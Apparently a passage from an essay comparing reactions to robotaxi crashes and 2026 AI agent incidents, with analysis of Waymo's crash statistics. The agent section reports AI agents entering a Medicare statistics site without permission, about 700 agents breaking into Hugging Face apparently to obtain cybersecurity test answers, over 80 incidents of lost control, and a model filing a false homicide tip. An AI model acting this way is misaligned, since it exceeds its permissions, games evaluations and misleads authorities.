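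Waymo told NHTSA about the collision the same day. The agency still opened an investigation five days later. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists the car's caution near schools and its behaviour after the impact among the subjects. The NTSB is investigating too. No state suspended Waymo's permits, but because the girl was not badly hurt, it is unclear from this case whether the prompt disclosure made officials more lenient.

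### Waymo's expansion

Waymo filed two recalls in 2026 for other safety problems. According to NHTSA, it filed one because its software might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on a fast road. The other concerned cars that might enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed, and NHTSA recorded that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a repair. In both cases the company limited where or when its cars could drive, which is close to what Austin had unsuccessfully asked for.

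Waymo kept growing despite all this. According to St-Pierre, the 2,895 vehicles in the November query were nearly three-quarters of the vehicles the company owned, which implies a fleet of about 3,900. In October, Claims Journal carried reports that Waymo planned to increase its fleet fivefold, to 20,000.

The most recent serious crashes, both in November 2026, seem to have begun with other drivers. In Phoenix, a speeding car hit a stopped Waymo and pushed it into a second one. Three people went to hospital, and the one with life-threatening injuries was reportedly the speeding driver, according to an entry in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents (*A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*). In Miami, by Waymo's account, another vehicle pushed a police car into a Waymo waiting at a light (The Machine Record, *A Waymo robotaxi and a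 Miami police cruiser collided in Little Havana*). Police were still investigating both crashes when the register recorded them, and neither had led to a suspension by early December.

### Why the outcomes differed

| | Uber | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst harm in these incidents | One death | One serious injury | A child's minor injuries and a cat's death |
| Other people whose mistakes contributed | Safety driver and pedestrian | Hit-and-run driver | Remote assistant, in one school-bus case |
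| Did regulators find that it withheld facts? | No | Yes | No |
| Public service at the time | None | A couple of hundred cars in San Francisco | Thousands of cars in several states |
| Strongest official response | Suspension in Arizona | Suspension in California, fines and a criminal case | Recalls and federal investigations |
| What happened to the programme | Restarted after nine months, sold in 2020 | Lost its funding in 2024 | Still expanding |

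Severity explains part of the pattern, since Waymo's incidents did the least harm and had the mildest consequences. It doesn't explain why Cruise lost more as a company than Uber, whose car had killed someone. The Uber crash had a worse outcome in one respect, though, because it left one of the company's own workers with a criminal conviction.

The most obvious reason for the difference between Uber and Cruise is that Cruise withheld facts, which seems to have made its position much worse. This accounts for all of Cruise's fines and much of the turnover among its executives. It is a less convincing explanation for the end of Cruise's programme, because Uber also lost its permission to test and later gave up its self-driving unit, although investigators did not complain that it had hidden anything.

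Fault is a poor predictor of the outcome. Uber's safety driver was distracted, and Cruise's car hit a pedestrian only after a human driver had knocked her into its path. Both companies could point to someone else's serious mistake, but states suspended them anyway. Blaming the safety driver may have helped Uber avoid prosecution, but it did not satisfy the governor.

In Arizona, Uber's good relationship with the governor did not protect it for long. The role of reputation is easier to see in California, where Cruise and Waymo were running similar cars in the same city under the same regulators in October 2023. The DMV suspended Cruise but not Waymo, which opened its California service to the general public the following year, so officials were not simply reacting against driverless cars. But Cruise had both the crash and a longer list of complaints against it, so the comparison can't show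 how much reputation alone mattered.

Having many users could protect a company from suspension, because politicians have a reason to hesitate before inconveniencing them. Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, so Arizona's suspension left nobody without a ride. By 2026, suspending Waymo would have affected riders in many cities. But the causation could also run the other way. Waymo may have so many users because it avoided a serious crash of its own making while it was small. Its owner, Alphabet, also kept paying for it after General Motors and Uber had stopped paying for their own self-driving programs.

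Three companies are too few to show which of at least five possible explanations was decisive. The explanations also overlap, since Cruise had a worse injury, worse disclosure, a worse reputation and fewer users than Waymo did in 2026. The timing differed too, because Uber's crash was the first of its kind and Waymo's incidents came after many Americans had seen robotaxis on their own streets.

Comparisons within one company are more informative, because its reputation and number of users stay roughly the same. Waymo's incidents suggest that the public and regulators respond to different things. The death of a cat named KitKat led to a rally, national news coverage and a call for county votes, but no recall. The school-bus violations injured nobody but led to a recall and three federal investigations. Regulators seem to have responded to the risk of future harm, whereas much of the public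 response to KitKat's death was due to who he was.

The three cases can't show that people were harsher on a machine than they would have been on a person without a comparison to similar crashes by human drivers. They also can't show how often a reaction is large, because they are famous for the large reactions they drew. The California DMV received 888 reports of collisions involving automated vehicles between 2014 and November 2025, according to Axios. A fair estimate of how often people react strongly would have to start with all of those collisions, including the hundreds that hardly anyone noticed.

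## Official and public reactions to AI agent and chatbot incidents

Several incidents in 2026 involved AI agents, which are software systems that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction. Nobody was injured and the known damage was small, but officials reacted strongly. Many of their complaints were about how late the companies had told them about the incidents.

### The Australian Medicare portal

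Early on June 19, 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally to research medical spending got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information, or deleted anything. These details come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

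Australians learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. The timeline shows where the time went:

| Period | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 days | OpenAI had yet to document the breach, which it found in a review of past agent runs |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 days | OpenAI's security team knew but had not told Australia |
| September 10 to 24 | 14 days | Officials found OpenAI's email, confirmed the weakness and prepared an announcement |

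Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), he had expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained that the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government. He also objected that OpenAI had written to a public-facing mailbox instead of contacting the government directly, as Kobie (2026) explains in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*.

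The Australian government caused some of the delay. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. But OpenAI was responsible for waiting 29 days to email the agency after learning of the breach. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and conceded that this "was not good enough". Kwon also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

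In November Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as "minor". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that his government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned and announced plans to create an AI safety regulator and change the criminal law.

The direct harm explains very little of this response. The delay accounts for much of Albanese's first statement and for the plan to penalise companies that do not report incidents quickly. Fear of worse incidents was probably the main reason for the other measures, such as independent safety checks on AI models. The review by the prime minister's department (PM&C), *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timing and method of OpenAI's notice inadequate. But it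 placed the incident's significance "less in its immediate cyber impacts than in what it revealed" about how prepared Australia was for more capable AI, which is close to a definition of signal value.

The breach did not cause all of the new policy either. Australia was already preparing AI laws for 2027, and ministers had been calling for tighter regulation before they knew about the breach, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

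### Comparison with human hackers

Albanese was also prime minister when human criminals carried out two much more harmful hacks. In October 2022, hackers stole data on about 9.7 million current and former customers of Medibank, a health insurer, and later published some people's medical claims online. In 2024, hackers took data on 12.9 million people from MediSecure, a prescription delivery service. InDaily Queensland's *Get used to it* (2024) reports that the stolen files included Medicare numbers and people's reasons for taking medication.

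Albanese called the Medibank hack a "serious criminal act", according to The New Daily (2022). Australia's Department of Home Affairs described a federal police operation, intelligence staff working beside Medibank's technicians, and plans for a new national cyber security strategy. In 2024, Australia sanctioned a Russian man it held responsible. Albanese's reaction to the MediSecure hack was more resigned. He called it "very significant" and warned that it "won't be the last" (SBS News, *Albanese says MediSecure hack 'very significant'*), and he encouraged Australians to become more aware of cyber threats.

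OpenAI drew a far larger reaction per person affected than either group of criminals did. But the three cases differ in more than who did the hacking. The criminals meant to do harm, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI did. By 2024 Australians had already lived through several large thefts of personal data, so another revealed little new, whereas the Medicare breach was the first of its kind in the country. The government also knew whom to contact at OpenAI, and Kwon flew from the United States to answer the committee's questions, which no ransomware gang would do.

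Companies can also face severe consequences when a human hacks them. In 2023 a hacker gained access to about 257 accounts at a business of Bendigo and Adelaide Bank. A regulator has since obtained an A$8 million court order against the bank, according to Cedar News' *Australian watchdog secures $8M Court order against Bendigo and Adelaide, Australia Bank* (2026). The order amounts to about A$31,000 per account.

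A fairer comparison would be with a human researcher at a foreign company who got into the same portal without permission and did no damage, and whose employer waited 29 days to report it. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, thought such a person would fare worse than OpenAI. "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking," he said in The Straits Times. In November, Albanese did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether OpenAI had avoided criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law. The review suggested a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to stop its AI model from doing harm. Although the political response was severe, the machine and its maker may have faced less punishment than a human and their employer would have.

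### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, including one on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the model filled out a form indicating it might have information about one of the cases.

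The tip was marked as spam, so it did almost no direct harm, but a plausible false tip can waste detectives' time or raise a family's hopes. The police also pointed to the effect on families, saying that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families", in Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives October 7 as the date Anthropic told the police, which was 81 days after the model sent the form. OpenAI had taken 83 days to tell Services Australia.

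The police objected to both the act and the delay, but the delay was the more practical complaint, because a detective who followed up the tip would have needed to know within days that it was worthless. Fear of worse incidents seems to have mattered less than it did in Canberra, since the department was not proposing rules for AI.

The story became national news within two days of Anthropic's call. Landymore's (2026) report for Futurism, a technology news site, ran under a headline that began "Police Furious". Tip lines also receive false tips from people, and one that nobody acted on would hardly attract such coverage. But a person who sends a false tip does not usually work for a company that then announces it. Anthropic also reported a separate incident at the same time, in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped, so readers had some reason to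 see the tip as part of a pattern.

### Hugging Face and California's lawsuit

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to California's later complaint, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets, but the company found no effect on its other public models, datasets or applications. These figures appear in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

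This was more serious than the other two incidents because the agents attacked a working business for days. OpenAI announced it on July 21 and called it "unprecedented". Early reactions mostly expressed alarm about what it implied. SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* asked whether the break-in offered a glimpse of the future, and Australian experts argued that the country needed more control over its own AI.

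On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco. Bonta made two main claims:

- OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, which would violate the state's Unfair Competition Law.
- Its development of dangerous models without adequate safeguards is a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights that a community shares.

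Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The lawsuit is only partly about the break-in. Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the practices at issue. The civil penalties would be $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The complaint states that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted each one as a single violation by both defendants, the penalties would be

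80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. But on this count the penalties would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, and the orders would matter far more.

Delay in disclosure was a smaller issue than in Australia or Philadelphia because OpenAI had announced the break-in within the month. California complained instead that the company had disclosed only 27 of at least 80 incidents. The public nuisance claim is almost entirely about future harm, since Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure and institutions. No court has ruled on these allegations.

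By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age. Officials' reactions in Australia and California are therefore a poor guide to the usual response, just as the reaction to Cruise is a poor guide to the usual response to a robotaxi collision.

### Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

Lawsuits over suicides involve much graver harm than any of the agent incidents, and the victims are identifiable people, but responsibility is harder to settle. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation and that OpenAI rushed the model to market. OpenAI responded in court that Adam had misused the product, that he had been at risk before he began using it, and that ChatGPT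 had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Megan Garcia of Florida sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided who was responsible for his death.

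In chatbot suicide cases, the user and the victim are the same person, which is not true of most crashes. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, mock jurors who could no longer blame an AI often shifted its share of the blame to the user or the victim. In a suicide case, either shift would put more blame on the person who died. A teenager's messages also shape the chatbot's replies, so a company can argue that the user helped produce the harmful output. A pedestrian has no such influence over a robotaxi. The families answer that a company should expect vulnerable teenagers to use its product and design it accordingly.

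In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for urging her boyfriend, in calls and text messages, to go through with his suicide. The judge ordered her to serve 15 months in jail. The Raines and Garcia sued for damages, which are a milder consequence than jail, but their cases differ too much from Carter's in conduct and evidence for her conviction to set a standard.

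The families are reacting mainly to the deaths themselves, and late reporting to officials plays little part in their claims. There is also fear of worse harm, because other teenagers use the same products, but the cases would be serious without it. The Medicare breach was the opposite case, since officials agreed that it had done little direct harm.

### Public opinion and other complaints about AI

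Officials' statements do not show what the public thinks. Pew's February 2026 survey and JD Power's April 2026 survey can't show whether the agent incidents changed opinion, because both were about self-driving vehicles and came before the Medicare breach. To measure a change, pollsters would have needed to ask the same question about AI or its regulation before July and again after September. Even then, the change might have begun earlier, so researchers would also need the longer trend, as they did with AAA's polls around the Uber crash.

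The evidence that politicians expected public support is weaker. The Straits Times reported that Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher in Queensland, thought the Australian government had decided that people's concerns about such risks favoured taking action. This is one expert's reading of what ministers believed, and it doesn't measure public demand for regulation.

Any poll taken late in 2026 would also reflect anger unrelated to agents breaking into websites. Some people worry about losing their jobs to AI, which could happen even if every system worked as its maker intended. Others object to data centres. Before Albanese announced the breach, Australia was planning to make data centres supply their own energy and to cap their water use. It had also refused to let AI companies bypass copyright law when training their models.

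These complaints became harder to separate after the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic had local partners waiting for permission to build very large data centres in Australia. Abigail Boyd, a New South Wales politician who chairs an inquiry into data centres, said the state should consider the social harms of the technology when deciding on such applications. A breach of a health statistics website could therefore delay an unrelated building project, much as the Goiânia accident lowered the price of uncontaminated crops.

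Combining all these complaints would make the reaction to the agents' behaviour look larger than it was. For example, a resident who already opposed a data centre because of its water use might mention the Medicare breach at a planning hearing. Pollsters could reduce this problem by asking people why they want AI restricted, and by asking separately about companies with and without incidents.

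## Is a stricter standard for machines a mistake?

Whether people ask too much of machines depends partly on how safe the machines already are. In 2017, when Shariff and colleagues predicted outsized reactions, nobody had enough data to know how safe self-driving cars were. Waymo's cars have since driven enough miles without a person at the wheel for researchers to compare their injury rates with those of human drivers, but not yet their death rates.

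### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes its crash counts beside the number it would expect average human drivers to have over the same distance in the same places. Its counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval | Times as safe |
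|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% | 19 |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% | 5.6 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% | 5.5 |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals reflect only chance variation in Waymo's count and treat the human figure as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger.

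The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404. It had 7 with pedestrians instead of 93, and 9 with cyclists instead of 65. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, estimated a 96% reduction in intersection injury crashes, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

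Waymo's smallest improvement over human drivers was in rear-end crashes. It had 88 that injured someone, while human drivers would be expected to have 169. These crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers.

Waymo chose the methods behind these figures, so work by outsiders matters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Crash counts were hard to compare because companies had to report even trivial contact to NHTSA, while human drivers often don't report a dented bumper. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and company branding.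 They thought this likely or possible in 22% of cases.

By this measure, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

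Insurance claims also suggest that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo describes two studies it did with the insurer Swiss Re. The first covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no bodily injury claims. The second covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Because Waymo took part, the studies are not fully independent. Liability claims also depend on who was to blame, so they are a poor measure of how often people get hurt in crashes that another driver caused.

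Part of the safety benefit of robotaxis comes from trips with nobody inside to injure, such as the drive to collect a passenger. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless crashes with a national sample of police-reported ones. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had a passenger. Empty cars therefore explained about 42% of the gap in severity. The comparison does not cover how often crashes happen. Waymo's best reply is that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.

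All of these rates are for one company. Other robotaxi operators publish little or none of their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Jang compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, but 79% of the driverless crashes were still Waymo's.

### Choosing the human benchmark

"Safer than a human driver" can mean very different things, because human crash rates vary so much. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as its safest. If a comparison doesn't match the types of road that automated vehicles and humans drive on, the error could be as large as the whole safety margin that people demand.

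Waymo's benchmark covers passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Dense districts usually have more crashes, so the weighting tends to raise the human crash rate. Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas without this weighting. That may be one reason they found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures also cover different years and different kinds of crash.

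Waymo's safety advantage also depends on a correction for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate from about 2.6 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Without the correction, Waymo's cars would be 3.8 times as safe as human drivers instead of 5.6 times. Some correction is fair because Waymo has to report every alleged injury, but a national estimate may not suit each city. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

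Some mistakes in counting crashes make machines look more dangerous than they are. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each vehicle has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that collides with another car after 100 miles has the same record as each of those drivers, but it looks twice as dangerous if it is compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles. Nationally, there are 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

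The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, many of them in old cars. This is the right comparison for finding out whether robotaxis make a city's roads safer, since those drivers are on the roads too. But a sober person deciding whether to drive or hail a robotaxi needs a comparison with unimpaired, attentive drivers. Waymo uses a model of such a driver in its own testing, but says nobody knows how many miles these people drive, so it can't calculate their crash rate. The second Swiss Re study did compare Waymo with people driving recent car models, and the reductions were still 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury.

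In a hypothetical example from Koopman and Widen, every automated vehicle has automatic emergency braking and most older cars don't. The automated fleet may then have fewer deaths even though its software drives worse than a person would in the same car. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. The comparison with recent models suggests that newer equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage in insurance claims.

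### Why deaths take so long to count

Deaths are what people fear most, and they are too rare to settle the question early. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, worked out the problem in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which is a chance of p = 0.0000000109 in any one mile. If a fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers, its chance of driving n miles without a death is

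(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≈ e<sup>−pn</sup>

To be 95% confident that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, this chance has to fall to 5%:

n = −ln(0.05) / p = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles, almost that distance, but Koopman's *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* counts two fatal crashes that involved its cars, one with three vehicles and one with seven. One death during the test raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

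Those distances are based on counting each death entirely against the fleet being tested. Koopman prefers to divide a death equally among the vehicles in the crash, regardless of fault, because this matches the way the national rate divides all deaths by all miles. Waymo's total is then 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 deaths. That is nearer to half the human rate, since a human-driven fleet averages one fatal crash in 100 million miles. Koopman calls it roughly comparable to human driving because he uses the fleet's 63% chance of at least one fatal crash over that distance instead of the average number of crashes. He is right that either reading rests on far too little data.

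A national rate is also a crude standard for city taxis, because it includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo does not report deaths separately and acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Instead, it cites a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about familiar kinds of crash, but a simulation based on human crashes can't show new kinds that only a machine would cause.

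Estimating a death rate accurately takes much longer than ruling out a high one. To estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles. Its software would change many times along the way, so the estimate would partly describe versions no longer in use.

### Does Waymo meet the standard people ask for?

The surveys in China and South Korea implied that automated vehicles should be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Waymo's overall record meets that standard for injuries, airbag deployments and serious injuries, if its benchmark for human drivers is right. Even at the pessimistic end of each interval, its vehicles would be at least 4.4 times as safe.

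The result is less clear in individual cities. Measured by injury crash rate, Waymo's cars were 2.9 times as safe as human drivers in Los Angeles, 3.5 times as safe in Phoenix and 10 times as safe in San Francisco. Most of this difference comes from the human drivers, whose rate was more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo's rate was slightly lower in Phoenix than in San Francisco.

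The four-to-five-fold figure was mainly about deaths, and nobody can yet say whether it has been met. Showing that a fleet is four times as safe as human drivers would take about 1.1 billion miles without a death, and showing that it is five times as safe would take almost 1.4 billion. According to Koopman and Widen, the surveys also implied that people would broadly accept the risk only if the cars were about a hundred times as safe as human drivers, which Waymo has not come close to showing.

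### The case that the stricter standard is an error

If automated vehicles are safer than the drivers they would replace, keeping them off the road leads to more deaths. Suppose human drivers on some set of roads cause 1,000 deaths a year and automated vehicles would cause 900. Waiting five years for a version that causes only 250 would lead to 500 more deaths over those years than deploying the first version now, unless the wait made the better version arrive sooner.

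Kalra and David Groves made this argument in another RAND report, *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing automated vehicles once they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The earlier start nearly always saved more lives over time, in some cases hundreds of thousands, across many assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. One reason is that the vehicles improve by driving, so a ban also delays safer versions. Waymo cites this research to explain why it doesn't wait for perfect technology.

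Nobody could confirm that a car causes 10% fewer deaths without billions of miles of driving, and by then the car would already have been deployed. Koopman and Widen object that the policy could expose people to more danger now in return for benefits that may never come. They cite the death in Tempe, which happened long before a fleet as safe as human drivers would have been expected to kill anyone. Even if the cars were slightly safer, they would still kill many people, and the public reaction could delay the technology longer than a strict rule would.

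Waymo's record supports a stronger version of the argument, because its cars reduce crashes by much more than 10%. Average human drivers would have had 55 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths over the same distance. If regulators had kept the cars off the road and people had driven those miles, most of those crashes would probably have happened. Some riders would have walked, taken a train or stayed at home instead, and robotaxis drive many miles empty. But robotaxis crash at about a fifth of the human rate, so each mile they drive reduces crashes as long as it replaces more than a fifth of a mile of human driving.

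After the IIHS study appeared, Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complained that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*). He warned against "overreactions caused by a single viral video".

Stephen Breyer made a similar complaint about regulation in general in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), when he was a federal appeals judge. He argued that public alarm leads Congress to write strict laws and agencies apply them with cautious assumptions about uncertain science, so huge sums go to small risks while larger ones are neglected. In one case from his own court, a company was fighting an order to spend another $9.3 million on a New Hampshire waste site that was already mostly clean. Children could safely have eaten small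 amounts of its soil on 70 days a year, and the extra work would have raised this to 245 days, but no children played there because the site was a swamp. Breyer wanted a small group of experienced officials, protected from political pressure, to set priorities across agencies.

In *Risk and Reason* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributed such misdirected rules largely to mistakes in judgment, including the neglect of probability that he and Zeckhauser later described. He wanted regulators to compare costs and benefits before acting on public fear. On this view, officials who spend months on one robotaxi injury have less time for speeding and drunk driving, which kill far more people.

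### The case that it is reasonable

Koopman and Widen accept that automated vehicles should cause less harm overall than human drivers, but think this is only one of several conditions. In their view, an acceptably safe vehicle has to:

- cause no more harm than human drivers in comparable conditions;
- avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups;
- avoid driving negligently;
- follow the industry's agreed safety standards;
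- meet regulators' requirements for specific risks, not just for the total;
- deal with ethical and equity concerns.

A car could do very well on the first condition and fail the others. Some of these concerns are about facts nobody knows yet, while others would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts.

**Faults that a whole fleet shares.** The Cruise recall showed that one software fault can affect every car in a fleet, so a single crash can be a reason to worry about all of them. Suppose that a new fleet has a 10% chance of containing a fault that makes crashes ten times as frequent, and that it crashes soon after it starts driving. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance of the fault becomes

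(0.10 × 10) / (0.10 × 10 + 0.90 × 1) = 1 / 1.9 ≈ 53%

After one crash, the expected crash rate rises from 1.9 to 5.7 times the normal rate. Someone who reasons correctly should therefore be about three times as worried about every car in the fleet.

How soon the first crash comes matters. In the distance over which one crash would be normal, a faulty fleet would probably have about ten. If the first crash comes only at the end of that distance, the chance of the fault falls to about 0.01%. A first crash should make people more suspicious only if it comes within about a quarter of that distance, which is about 23 million miles for deaths at the national rate. If it comes later, the fleet's record should reassure them, because the crash-free miles are stronger evidence than the crash.

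Weighing a harm against the system's driving record helps to separate reasonable alarm from overreaction. By that measure, the Tempe death would be a bad sign about Uber's software, whereas one more ordinary injury crash would be little evidence about a fleet that has driven 271 million miles. But a long record counts for less after a major software change. Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a single new release, when its cars had already driven many millions of miles.

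Shared software also makes the statistics less reliable, because the usual confidence intervals assume that crashes happen independently. Koopman and Widen describe events that could affect hundreds of cars at once, such as a power cut that disables traffic signals, an overloaded phone network or a bad update. A fleet could have an excellent average for years and then have many severe crashes in one day. Past averages can't rule this out, so it makes sense to ask for evidence about how a company tests its updates and how fast it can withdraw them.

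A technology can make people safer on average while leaving one group worse off, including people who did not agree to the risk. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves road deaths, but the remaining victims are all children getting on or off school buses. They also quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubted that people would accept a vehicle that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, even though it would save 900 lives overall.

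In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, the philosopher Antti Kauppinen gives a reason for treating these deaths differently. Kauppinen imagines three students who race home and jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can't stop, and can avoid them only by steering at a man on the footpath. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to hit the innocent man to save the three, because the students created the danger. By the same principle, people who choose to use a self-driving vehicle should by default bear more of the risk than innocent people outside it. Kauppinen adds that a person may be better than software at seeing who created a danger. This is a reason to limit automated driving around people, though the reduction in total harm could outweigh this concern.

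So far, the evidence does not show Waymo shifting risk in this way. Its injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists, at least as much as its injury crashes overall. These broad categories could still hide an increased risk to a smaller group, such as children near school buses. Pedestrians did not agree to the risk from human drivers either, so their lack of consent, a strong objection to a machine that increases their risk, is a weaker one when the machine reduces it.

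**Negligence.** The law does not excuse a driver who runs a red light and kills someone because of 30 years without an accident. Koopman and Widen want to judge a "computer driver" the same way, by whether it took the care that a person of ordinary prudence would have taken. In another of their examples, automated vehicles reduce pedestrian deaths by 90% but cause every remaining death by rolling through stop signs. Each victim's family could still fairly say that the death was easy to prevent and that any human driver would have been held responsible for it.

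Koopman therefore wants separate measures for total harm and for blameworthy driving. He opposes counting only the crashes that were the robotaxi's fault, which some of Waymo's supporters prefer. A car that brakes abruptly could be rear-ended many times without ever being at fault, and its passengers would still get hurt. Companies also have an interest in blaming someone else. In one case Koopman describes, two robotaxis hit a vehicle on a tow truck, and their company blamed the vehicle for being "improperly" positioned but later recalled the software. In another, a robotaxi turned across the path of a speeding oncoming car, and its company counted the crash as mostly the other driver's fault, although the robotaxi had also made a mistake.

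Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind less often than they hit human-driven ones, which is some reassurance about abrupt braking. In Jang's sample of more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them, whereas the two numbers are equal for human drivers.

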